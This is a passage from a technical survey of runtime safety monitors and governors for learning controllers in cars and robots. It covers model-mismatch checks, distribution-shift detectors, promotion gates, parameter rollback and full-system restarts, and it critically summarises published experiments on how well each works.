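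Suppose that in the car's model, full braking gives a deceleration of between 6 and 9 m/s². After a tenth of a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the speed must then be between 19.1 and 19.4 m/s. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the car is still travelling at 19.7 m/s, so the test fails at the first check.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those of the Simplex architecture. Engineers use both in the same way, but ModelPlex monitors are proved correct and check compliance with the whole model as well as the controller's decisions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors reveal only part of their state, which is necessary for any real car.

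A failed test shows that the proof no longer applies, but the warning may come too late. In the slippery-road example, the car is about 31 metres from the obstacle when the test fails, and it needs 65 metres to stop when braking at 3 m/s². ModelPlex helps more when the mismatch appears during an earlier, less critical manoeuvre.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) builds such a monitor into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. While observations match the model, the learner may explore only control choices that the proof covers, so the proof still holds. When the monitor detects a mismatch, the learner stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn a way back to states that the model describes. In a test on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, the learner kept the performance benefits of reinforcement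 learning.

The two modes offer different levels of assurance. The safety proof depends on the model, so it no longer applies after the mismatch, when the system is trying to return to modelled conditions. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* addresses part of this gap by starting with several candidate models. For the car, these might describe dry, wet and icy roads, and the learner would drop a model once observations contradicted it.

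### Shift in the inputs

The third family measures distribution shift. Let Q be the distribution of the reference data, usually the training set, and P the distribution in service. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and becomes infinite if P contains values that Q rules out. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, it equals Δ²/(2σ²).

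Although the divergence has no units, one threshold does not suit every system. If a reactor's temperature normally varies by 0.5 kelvin and the reactor is now running 2 kelvin warmer, the divergence is 8. If a car's speed readings normally vary by 5 m/s and the sensor starts to read 2 m/s too low, the divergence is 0.08. A monitor with a threshold of 1 would shut down the reactor, even if it still had 8 kelvin of margin, and would miss the sensor fault that made the car in the previous section hit the obstacle at 9 m/s.

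For camera images, nobody can write down P and Q. The *maximum mean discrepancy* avoids this by comparing samples:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the reference data, y and y′ are independent draws from service, and k is a similarity score that is high for close pairs. If the two sources match, pairs within a source are no more alike than pairs across sources, and the result is zero. The designer has to choose what counts as close, and the estimate needs a batch of data. At ten readings a second, collecting 50 readings takes five seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s covers 100 metres.

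Sequential change detection updates its score with every reading instead. The best-known method, *CUSUM* (short for cumulative sum), calculates

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + log(p₁(z_k)/p₀(z_k))),

where p₀ is the normal distribution of the readings and p₁ is the distribution after the suspected change. Readings that fit p₁ better push the sum up, the others push it down, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold.

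CUSUM is strongest on small, lasting changes. Suppose a signal shifts by one standard deviation, and engineers set each monitor to average one false alarm in 10,000 checks. A monitor that tests each reading separately needs about 300 checks to detect the shift, or 30 seconds at ten checks a second. By a standard approximation, CUSUM needs about 15 checks, or 1.5 seconds. After the change, its sum grows by an average of D(p₁‖p₀) per check, which is 0.5 here, and the alarm threshold is about 7.4. The Kullback-Leibler divergence therefore also determines how quickly a monitor can detect a change. The same sum works on motion residuals and could detect the 5 percent slope.

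### Departure from a reference policy

The fourth family compares the primary controller's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same situation s. If the controller's policy π assigns probabilities to actions, the measure is the divergence D(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)). If the controller always gives one command, the measure can be the difference |u − u_ref|. Either measure can detect when a bad update has damaged the network, even while the car is far from any obstacle.

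But the size of the departure is a poor measure of the danger. When the obstacle is 100 metres away, a network that briefly accelerates at 3 m/s² where the reference would coast does no harm. At 33.3 metres, a network that brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6 departs by only 1 m/s² but hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. A learning system also has to depart from its old policy to improve.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use the policy's own previous plan as the reference. Their robots plan a series of actions, carry out the first few and plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. At each step, the monitor samples many plans, measures their distance from the previous step's samples over the period where they overlap, and adds that distance to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit calibrated on successful runs.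 A robot whose plans alternate between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right soon exceeds the limit.

The first detector can miss a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. Agia and colleagues therefore add a vision-language model, which uses video of the robot and a description of the task to judge whether the robot is making progress. One such model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, so it suits only failures that don't need an immediate response. The two detectors together caught over 97 percent of failures, and 18 percent more than either did alone.

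Instead of a reference policy, a monitor can also use an ensemble, several copies of a network trained from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) tested this with five copies of a policy for a robot arm that picks up sweets. The ensemble's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores worse than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the policy failed under familiar conditions, the copies tended to propose the same wrong action.

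### Why novelty is not danger

The next table applies all four measures to a car at 20 m/s. It assumes that a laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles independently of the network.

| Event | Stopping margin | Motion mismatch | Input shift | Action departure | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covers the verges, but the road is dry | Unchanged | None | Large | Small | None |
| The brakes lose half their strength | Unchanged | None until hard braking | None | None | High |
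| The speed sensor reads 2 m/s too low | Too large | Distance shrinks faster than the speed reading implies | Small | Small | High |
| The network ignores a lorry of a familiar type | Shrinks | None | None | Large if the reference brakes | High |
| A retrained network brakes earlier than before | Larger than before | None | None | Large | None |

The snow gets the highest input score but is harmless, while the lorry looks just like the training data. Researchers call inputs from outside the training distribution *out-of-distribution* data, and much of the work on monitoring neural networks is about detecting them.

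In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined how much safety a perfect detector would provide. They already knew which test images were out of distribution, so they could simulate a detector that rejected all of those and accepted everything else. They combined 27 sets of unusual images with two types of network, for 54 scenarios, and counted how many of the network's mistakes the detector would have stopped.

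Some of the sets contained objects from classes that the network had never learned. These should suit the detector best, since the network cannot classify any of them correctly. In most of these scenarios, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the network's mistakes, because the network also misclassified ordinary images. Results were worse when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker. The detector then also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. In one example, the network classified about 94 percent of the original images correctly, and still about 80 percent after the first step of brightening.

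Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. The choice of measure changed the ranking of six existing monitors. They also found a simple way to improve monitors, which usually treat every training image as an example of normal operation. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and leaving those images out of one monitor's examples raised the share of mistakes it caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision.

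The proposal to detect errors instead of novelty is a problem for anyone who wants an algorithm-agnostic monitor. Whether an image is novel depends only on the data, but whether a network gets it wrong also depends on the network, so the ideal error detector changes with every retraining. The stopping margin avoids this problem because it describes the machine rather than the network.

Lin and colleagues show the same gap in a control task. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass in the simulation. For many settings, the likelihood of the resulting motion under the training data dropped sharply while the pole stayed well within its limits. In those cases, a novelty alarm would have stopped the network unnecessarily.

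They then tested their path-predicting monitor on two simulated cars. *Recall* is the share of real violations that the monitor predicted, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that were right.

| Test | Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, five laser rays missing | Plain prediction | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Small car, five laser rays missing | With allowance and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 |
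| Race car among five others | Plain prediction | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Race car among five others | With allowance and retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The retraining updates the monitor's own predictor on the cases it got most wrong. It accounts for most of the improvement with the missing rays, since the allowance alone reached a recall of only 0.56. But it makes the monitor a learning system too, and nobody has verified its predictor. In the race-car test, about four in ten alarms were false.

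*TAIL-Safe*, by Ahmed and Begum, combines a novelty score, based on whether the scene resembles the training data, with scores for whether the object is visible to the camera and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. The novelty score uses the Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)), which measures how far an input z lies from the training average μ, scaled by the spread Σ of the training data. A small network weights the three scores according to the stage of the task, and a second network predicts the worst combined score on the rest of the run.

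The weighting was essential. With equal weights, the monitor recognised no safe run as safe, because the gripper always hides the object during the grasp. An unusual view is a bad sign during the approach but normal during the grasp a second later. The full system reached an AUROC of 0.999 and gave 410 milliseconds of warning on average. It misclassified 0.84 percent of unsafe cases as safe and 1.58 percent of safe cases as unsafe.

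The real arm succeeded in all 50 runs on each of two tasks when the monitor corrected its actions, and in 20 to 25 percent of runs without the monitor. The baseline is approximate at best, since 25 percent of 50 runs would be 12.5 successes. These results apply to rigid objects on a table, displaced by at most 5 centimetres and rotated by at most 30 degrees. Beyond that range the monitor's predictions become unreliable, which limits its use in unexpected situations.

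### When can a detector learn to recognise novelty?

A detector normally learns from familiar data alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when this can work at all. They call the problem learnable if some training method A satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

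S is a set of n familiar examples, R is the expected error on a mixture of familiar and novel data, and inf R(h) is the lowest error that any detector of the chosen type could achieve. The condition must hold for every mixture under consideration, including those with kinds of novelty that the training data gives no indication of.

Fang and colleagues prove that no method of detecting novel data succeeds in general if familiar and novel data can overlap. Suppose a dim, grainy image can come either from an ordinary evening or from a failing camera. The detector should accept the image if cameras rarely fail and reject it if they often do. The training data all come from working cameras, so they don't show how often cameras fail.

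Even without overlap, the problem is learnable for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible images is astronomical, and learnability guarantees success only as the amount of data grows without limit. Detection is learnable, however, for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training set.

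Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) qualifies this by showing that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Neither result shows that novelty and danger are equivalent, so a team that adds a novelty detector to a governor still has to decide which kinds of novelty matter for its machine, and test those.

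*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a neural network that inspects rear-axle welds at a Renault plant. Working with Renault staff, the researchers chose brightness and blur as the conditions that affected the network most, then set the monitor's limits by testing where the network's accuracy dropped sharply. In an independent evaluation on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90 to 100 percent of badly degraded images, but 21 to 32 percent of its alarms were false.

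### False alarms and delay

A monitor that makes 10 checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, or one every 17 minutes. If the fault it is meant to detect occurs once in 1,000 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for every real fault, and a human operator would soon stop paying attention. *TAIL-Safe*'s false alarm rate of 1.58 percent, at 20 checks a second, produces more than 1,100 false alarms per hour of safe operation.

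The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. Kaakai and Raffi argue that in a well-designed system a single wrong output does not cause an accident, but persistent errors might. They propose a monitor that uses data from a recent period, though they had no results for it yet.

If false alarms are independent, waiting for each extra check divides their number by 10,000. But glare from a wet road lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so it can cause false alarms at consecutive checks. The third column of the next table assumes that each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of continuing at the next check, with the same overall rate of 1 in 10,000. The last two columns assume that a real fault triggers an alarm at 90 percent of checks.

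| Alarms required in a row | False alarms if independent | False alarms if they tend to persist | Average time to detect a real fault | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 an hour | 1.8 an hour | 0.11 s | 2 m |
| 2 | One in 2,800 hours | 0.9 an hour | 0.23 s | 5 m |
| 3 | One in 28 million hours | 0.45 an hour | 0.37 s | 7 m |
| 5 | Practically never | 0.11 an hour | 0.69 s | 14 m |
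| 12 | Practically never | One in 1,100 hours | 2.5 s | 51 m |

The first row of the third column is lower because persistent alarms come in clusters of two on average, and the table counts each cluster once. Two alarms in a row are enough for most purposes if alarms are independent, but if they persist, achieving a rate of about one in 1,000 hours requires twelve in a row. The car then travels 51 metres before the monitor reacts, which is more than its stopping distance of 37.3 metres.

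The stopping margin leaves no room for such waiting, because every extra check uses up two metres of road. Alarms about novelty or model mismatch can lead to a milder response than emergency braking, such as switching the governor to the slippery-road trigger of 70.7 metres until the alarm clears. A false alarm then causes some unnecessary caution, which may be acceptable 3.6 times an hour, although emergency stops at that rate would not be.

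## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

A governor that supervises a learning system can act on the learning as well as on the machine. For example, a car's network might retrain every night on the day's driving, and one night's training might produce a version that brakes too late. If the governor catches this before the car uses the new version, it can keep the old one. If the new version is already in use, the governor can reload the old one, which is called parameter rollback. If the car is already too close to an obstacle, only physical recovery helps.

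| Operation | When it happens | What it restores | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an update | Before the new version controls anything | Nothing, since nothing has changed yet | Any faults in the old version |
| Parameter rollback | After the new version has been in control | Every parameter, exactly | The car's speed and position, and any damage |
| Physical recovery | When the machine is in or near danger | A safe state, if one is still within reach | The faulty parameters |

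A rollback can restore a controller's parameters exactly, but not the physical state of the system it controls. If the governor reloads the old network when the car is 25 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the car still hits it at 10 m/s, even if the reload takes no time and the brakes respond at once. Similarly, reloading a reactor's controller doesn't remove heat or reverse the reactions that have already happened.

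### Rolling the estimate forward

Programmers protect long computations with checkpoints, which are saved states that a program can return to after a failure. In *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2018) explain that this does not work for a plant because driving it back to an earlier state is costly, and impossible for irreversible processes. Their method leaves the plant in its current state and repairs the controller's estimate of that state.

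Suppose a fault or an attacker corrupts the car's speed sensor. The controller still has a trusted state from N steps ago and a record of every command since then. For a plant with the linear model x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, it can calculate the present state as

x̂_k = A^N x̄_{k−N} + Σ A^{i−1} B u_{k−i}, summed over i = 1 to N.

The first term carries the trusted state x̄ forward to the present, and the sum adds the effect of each command. If the car was travelling at 20 m/s a second ago and has braked at 2 m/s² since, its speed is now 18 m/s. The controller uses the calculated values only for quantities that depend on the failed sensor.

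A detector usually needs several readings to notice a fault, so the most recent states may already be wrong when it raises an alarm. Kong and colleagues therefore hold new states in a buffer. A state becomes a checkpoint only after it has left the detector's window without an alarm.

The calculation also accumulates errors. If the model leaves out a 5 percent downhill slope, the speed estimate is wrong by 0.5 m/s after one second and by 5 m/s after ten, and the distance error grows from 0.25 to 25 metres. Kong and colleagues calculate a bound on this error and stop relying on the estimate when the bound exceeds what the task can tolerate.

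The experimenters tested the method on a small vehicle built from Lego parts that was meant to drive straight. Two seconds into the run, they fixed the left wheel's speed reading at a high value. Without the method, the controller slowed the left wheel to a standstill and the vehicle kept turning. With the method, the left wheel also stopped during the one-second detection delay, but then both wheels ran at nearly the same speed, and their speeds diverged only slowly. The controller regulated only the difference between the wheel speeds, so nothing corrected the turn the vehicle had already made.

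*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) describes repairing an estimate as shallow recovery. Deep recovery uses a dedicated controller to steer the plant back, and a repaired estimate can help that controller.

In *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) extend the method to nonlinear systems with nested control loops. They save the states of all the loops at the same instant and derive the longest time the system can tolerate bad sensor data. On a simulated ground robot, their estimates were much more accurate during sensor faults than those of a standard estimator without checkpoints.

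Rollback depends on a sound checkpoint. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes a system that discards the current window of states after an alarm and recovers from the window before it. An attack that stays below the detector's threshold for several windows can defeat this, because the system saves corrupted states as safe ones. Neural network snapshots have the same weakness.

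### Restarting the whole computer

The original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the primary controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can also crash the monitor or the backup controller. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, deal with this by restarting the whole computer. A hardware timer called a watchdog triggers the restart if the software fails to reset the timer in any control cycle. The computer then loads a fresh copy of all its software from read-only storage.

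The fresh copy removes corrupted parameters and every other software fault in memory. It also removes whatever a learning system has learned since engineers made the copy, unless they save that separately.

Nothing controls the machine during the restart, and the actuators hold their last command. The governor therefore passes a command from the primary controller only if it meets three conditions:

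1. After one control cycle, the state lies in the region from which the backup controller can recover.
2. If a restart follows that cycle, the state also lies in this region when the restart ends.
3. The machine breaks no safety rule in the meantime.

The backup controller's commands have to meet the same conditions, so the length of the restart matters a great deal. Jagtap and colleagues cut it from seconds to less than 250 milliseconds, with a control cycle of 50 milliseconds. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network proposes full throttle, which accelerates it at 3 m/s². Ignoring brake delay, a governor that never restarts can allow this for one cycle if the obstacle is at least 35 metres away. The required distance grows to 43 metres if a 250-millisecond restart might follow, and to 146 metres if the restart might take three seconds.

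A car can at least hold its brakes on during a restart, but no constant push keeps a pendulum upright for long. The set of states the pendulum can recover from therefore shrinks as the restart gets longer, and may vanish. Running the backup controller on a separate computer avoids this problem but needs extra hardware.

Jagtap and colleagues injected faults into the control software and the operating system while their board controlled a simulated pendulum and a laboratory model of a helicopter. They report that both stayed safe. Their guarantee assumes that a fault can stop the monitor and the backup controller from producing outputs but cannot alter those outputs, and that the system does not crash again before the backup controller can run.

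### Or's controller, step by step

A restart returns a network to the version its makers shipped. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) presents a governor that rolls the network back only one training step. The governor supervises the optimizer, the program that uses the network's errors to work out how to change its parameters.

Before training starts, the governor measures the *probe loss* y(θ₀), the error of the network with parameters θ₀ on a small, fixed set of examples that the optimizer never uses. It takes this value as its first reference, ŷ. It also saves a snapshot of the parameters and of the optimizer's internal state, such as its running averages of earlier updates. Each training step then goes as follows:

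1. The optimizer proposes a change Δθ, which would give the parameters θ_prop = θ + Δθ.
2. The governor measures the probe loss with these parameters and subtracts the reference: ν = y(θ_prop) − ŷ.
3. If ν is at most ε, the governor accepts the change, overwrites the snapshot with the new state, and moves the reference to (1 − α)ŷ + αy(θ_prop).
4. If ν is greater than ε, the governor reloads the snapshot and leaves the reference as it was.

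The reference is a moving average, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it follows new values. The threshold ε sets how far a loss can exceed the reference and still be accepted.

In the terms of the table above, the governor rejects an update before use in step 4, because the snapshot holds the state from just before the proposed change. This is the step that Or describes as a rollback.

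Like other algorithm-agnostic governors, this one tests only the result of a change, so whatever the optimizer proposes, every accepted state satisfies

y(θ_{t+1}) ≤ ŷ_t + ε.

The test is cheap as well. With 16 probe examples and 128 training examples per step, it adds about 4 percent to the computation.

In his experiment, Or trained two networks for 250 steps each: ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and a small Transformer that predicts the next character in a text. At step 120, he multiplied the gradients, which determine the direction and size of each parameter change, by 300 for ten steps. He repeated this with 20 random seeds, which set the random choices in training, and compared each run with an unprotected run with the same starting parameters and order of examples.

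In the unprotected runs, the probe loss rose sharply and then fell slowly, at a rate that varied widely between seeds. With the governor, it peaked lower and recovered faster and more uniformly. The size of the image classifier's parameters also returned to normal with the governor, but in the unprotected runs it stayed high until the end. The governor rarely intervened outside the fault period.

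Or's paper presents these results as graphs without a table, so it is hard to say how large the gain was. The fault was also sudden and very large, which is the easiest kind for this rule to detect. The paper compares the governor with unprotected training and with a simple rule based on the training loss, which reacted late and raised many false alarms. It does not compare the governor with gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps gradient size.

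### How a slow decline gets through

The guarantee limits each accepted loss relative to the reference, but the reference itself moves. Substituting the largest acceptable loss, ŷ_t + ε, into the formula for the moving average gives

ŷ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − α)ŷ_t + α(ŷ_t + ε) = ŷ_t + αε.

The reference can therefore rise by αε per step, or nαε over n steps, without any rejection. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, for example, it can rise by 0.02 per step, or 2.0 in 100 steps. These values are illustrative, since Or does not state the ones he used.

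An image classifier with ten classes, like the one in Or's test, has a loss of 2.3 when it is purely guessing. A network that starts with a loss of 0.5 could reach that level in about 80 steps, with the governor accepting every one. The governor could not then restore a good version, because it overwrites its only snapshot at each accepted step. Or's long-run bound is even looser and would allow the loss to rise by 20 in 100 steps.

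One remedy is to add a fixed limit, such as rejecting any loss more than 0.5 above the best so far. In the example, that would stop the decline after 16 steps. But a fixed limit can hinder a network that is adapting to new conditions, since its loss on the old probe examples may rise for good reasons. The governor should also keep some older snapshots.

Even a probe loss that never rises is weak evidence of physical safety. The loss is an average, so one of the 16 examples can get much worse while the others stay the same. If the network goes from near certainty about that example to giving the right answer a probability of 4 percent, the average rises by only 0.2 and the governor accepts the change, even if that example is the only one with a pedestrian in it. The method runs only during training and doesn't affect what a network does in service, and Or doesn't claim that it provides physical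 safety.

### Promotion gates and rollback for robot skills

A *promotion gate* applies the same idea to whole versions by testing each newly trained one before it replaces the one in service. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a gate works on simulated robot arms and what drawbacks it has. Each skill in their system is a neural network that learns by trial and error, and the system keeps numbered versions of it.

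They used a task in which two arms have to fit a peg into a hole. Training ran for 13 rounds, each of which produced a new candidate version. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the candidate with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its parameters. With four random seeds, this gave 12 damaged versions for each of three policies:

- The first policy put every candidate into service.
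- The gate ran the candidate and the current version 30 times each, and promoted the candidate only if its average reward was no more than 10 percent lower.
- The rollback policy put every candidate into service but restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three rounds.

| Policy | Damaged versions | Average drop in reward at the damaged round | Undamaged versions |
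|---|---|---|---|
| Promote everything | All 12 entered service | 14.5% | All entered service |
| Gate | Stopped all 12 | None | Rejected 22.5% |
| Rollback | Reversed 9 of 12 | 17.6% | No false alarms |

The gate's perfect score came from an easy test. Qin and colleagues had chosen the noise so that a damaged version would clearly fail, and all 12 were at least 16 percent worse than the version in service. The gate also rejected undamaged versions, at a rate of zero for two of the seeds, and 40 and 50 percent for the others. Some of these versions may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse, but nobody checked which ones were. The gate also needs 60 test runs per round, which would take much longer on a physical robot than in a simulator.

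The rollback policy missed three drops, of 6.0, 9.5 and 13.4 percent, because they were below the threshold. All three came from one seed. In a further test with weaker noise, the detector never flagged the mildest damage, which caused drops of less than 15 percent. It raised no false alarms in 12 checks on undamaged versions.

Both rules share the weakness of Or's moving reference. Suppose each round lowers the skill's reward by 7 percent, ignoring random variation. The gate compares each version only with the previous one, so it accepts them all. The rollback policy does nothing either, because each new reward is only 13.5 percent below the median of the last three rounds, which is the reward from two rounds earlier. After ten rounds, the skill has lost more than half its reward.

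A version that the gate rejects never moves the robot. Rollback, whatever its threshold, starts only after a bad version has been running, and it cannot repair what that version broke. Engineers can use both, with rollback for faults that the gate missed.

These results come from one simulated task, and the gate and rollback ran in the experiment's own control program, not in the robot's software. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* also reports that one method's best success rate in 20 rounds was 23.3 percent for one seed and 73.3 percent for another. Because success rates can be this unreliable, a gate that relied on a single good run would often promote a version that did well by chance, which is one reason to use average reward instead.

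### Changing versions in the middle of a task

Qin and colleagues also compared one network that controlled the arms throughout with four networks that took turns on a fixed schedule. All the networks had learned the whole task, and both arrangements had the same total training. The single network's best success rate averaged 95.0 percent over four seeds, compared with 3.3 percent for the rotating networks.

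The rotating networks often got the peg into the hole, but it usually came out again after the schedule switched control to the next network, which had never learned to continue from there. In runs where the peg went in, it was still in place at the end 73 percent of the time with the single network and 2 percent of the time with the rotating ones. Letting whichever network first got the peg in keep control raised the rotating networks' success rate from 3.3 to 26.7 percent.

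The experiment did not involve rollback, but a restored version that takes over mid-task is in much the same position. It has to continue from a state that another network produced, perhaps one it would never have reached itself. A governor should therefore change versions between tasks where possible, while the machine is at rest.

### The shield that stopped the robot

The same system had a safety filter that checked every action before it reached the arms. It limited their speed, kept them inside the workspace and blocked movement in a forbidden zone. To test it, Qin and colleagues inserted unsafe commands and ran each of six tasks 50 times with the filter and 50 times without. The filter removed 98.2 to 100 percent of the violations on the five tasks with one arm.

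It did so mostly by stopping the robot. The researchers placed the forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and whenever the arm came near it, the filter replaced the whole command with zeros. This happened on 75 to 100 percent of steps, depending on the task, and the robot completed none of the six tasks with the filter on.

The success rate fell on only one task, though, from 2.0 percent to zero. The robot completed none of the other five tasks even without the filter, and random, untrained networks controlled it on four of them. The test therefore can't show how much the filter would reduce a competent robot's performance. On the two-armed task, the filter removed only 34.9 percent of the violations because it monitored just one arm.

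In an earlier version of the experiment, a second fault caused the filter to block every action. The software passed it a fixed position inside the forbidden zone instead of the arm's real position. The researchers did not notice at the time because they counted violations, blocked actions and computing time but not completed tasks, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

Mehmood and colleagues guard against this in theory with their transparency result, which requires a governor to let safe commands through. Qin and colleagues recommend that before engineers test a filter with attacks, they check that it allows a movement already known to be good.

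Replacing a command with zeros is also unsafe on some machines. It holds a robot arm still, but a car whose command is an acceleration keeps moving towards the obstacle at 20 m/s.

### When the old version no longer fits

Rolling back ordinary software usually restores behaviour known to be good, but a learned skill's old parameters may no longer work. Qin and colleagues point out that the environment may have changed since the skill was trained. A robot may have a new gripper, for example, or its site may have a new layout.

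Suppose version 1 of the car's network learned to start braking 40 metres from an obstacle, when the brakes could deliver 6 m/s². The brakes have since worn and can deliver only half that deceleration, and version 2 has learned to brake earlier. Version 2 then develops a steering fault, and the governor restores version 1. The restored parameters match the original bit for bit, but the car now hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

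An old version is therefore just another candidate, and it should pass the promotion gate again under present conditions before it takes control. This test takes too long to run while the car is moving, so the backup controller has to stop the car first, using the present strength of the brakes. The governor can then test the old version.

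## Does the same monitor work equally well with different learning algorithms?

The proof that a governor keeps a machine inside the constraint set does not depend on the learning algorithm, so it should hold for any network. But when researchers kept the same governor and changed the learner, they found large differences in how well the networks did their jobs, how many interventions they needed, and how they behaved with the governor turned off.

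### 880 agents and four governors

When Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce studies of safe reinforcement learning for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, they found uneven comparisons. Some studies had tuned the settings of only the safe method, and in others the unprotected agents had to learn from a wider range of starting positions. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

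They therefore trained 880 agents under matched conditions with two standard algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns only from actions its current policy has just taken. SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses older experience and adds a reward for varied actions. The agents had to balance a pendulum within one radian of upright, or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit depended on its distance from the target and was about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

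The four governors were the combinations described earlier: a switch or a barrier filter, each with either a precomputed region or a simulated backup manoeuvre. The pendulum had only the switch with simulation. Hamilton and colleagues also varied the training:

- Some agents trained without a governor, with or without a penalty for breaking a safety rule.
- Others trained under the governor, with or without a penalty for each intervention.
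- A last group trained with "corrected actions". Whenever the governor intervened, the training data recorded its command instead of the agent's.

Each of the 88 combinations had ten random seeds. After training, every agent attempted its task 100 times with the governor on and 100 times with it off.

The pendulum gives the clearest comparison of the algorithms. When both were trained with corrected actions on the same task with the same governor, SAC scored 985 out of 1,000 whether the governor was on or off, while PPO scored 851 with it on and 307 with it off. With the governor off, the PPO-controlled pendulum left the permitted range after an average of 65 of the 200 steps. All the other combinations scored at least 982 either way.

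Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the governor's interventions near the limits kept PPO from exploring alternatives. PPO's learning method may also have contributed, because its updates assume that the recorded actions came from its own policy, and the governor's commands did not. SAC can learn from actions that did not come from its own policy.

The docking tests are less useful for comparing the algorithms because SAC rarely docked, with or without a governor. The reward values were chosen for PPO. The next table shows the percentage of PPO runs in which the spacecraft docked in two dimensions.

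| Governor | Trained without it or a penalty: on | Trained with it: on | Trained with it: off | Trained with it and a penalty: on | Trained with it and a penalty: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, precomputed region | 60 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 89 |
| Switch, simulated manoeuvre | 73 | 92 | 34 | 73 | 46 |
| Barrier filter, precomputed region | 61 | 96 | 23 | 93 | 80 |
| Barrier filter, simulated manoeuvre | 49 | 96 | 19 | 95 | 77 |

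Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its performance drops considerably without the governor. The agents trained under a barrier filter without a penalty were heavily dependent. Penalising interventions usually reduced dependence, but not always, as the second row shows. Dependence also varied between seeds, even with the same algorithm, task and governor.

They recommend the switch with a precomputed region for training because, they say, it intervenes at the last moment and leaves the agent more room to explore. The data support this only weakly. Each governor's results include a group of agents that trained and took this test without a governor. These four groups should differ only by chance, yet their docking rates ranged from 20 to 47 percent. Gaps of 20 points between governors may therefore be due to chance, although a fall from 96 to 23 percent is hard to explain that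 way.

Agents can also dock unsafely. In the first row, the agents trained without a penalty docked in 83 percent of runs with the governor off, but they broke the speed limit on an average of 155 of 230 steps. Those trained with the penalty broke it about once per run.

### Did the constraint hold for every learner?

Some of the docking scores are hard to reconcile with a governor that always enforces the speed limit. The scoring deducts at least 0.1 for every step above the limit, and all other deductions total at most about 3 per run. The agents that trained under the precomputed switch without a penalty averaged −22.5 with the governor on. By this scoring, they must have been over the limit for much of each run.

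The governor and the scoring may have used slightly different limits. The three-dimensional test is consistent with this explanation. The precomputed switch never intervened against agents trained with the penalty, but the same agents broke the speed limit about once per run with the governor off. Hamilton and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. It doesn't refute the proof, but a governor's guarantee covers only the rule built into it, and testers may be counting violations of a different rule. Such a difference shows up only when agents operate close to the limit.

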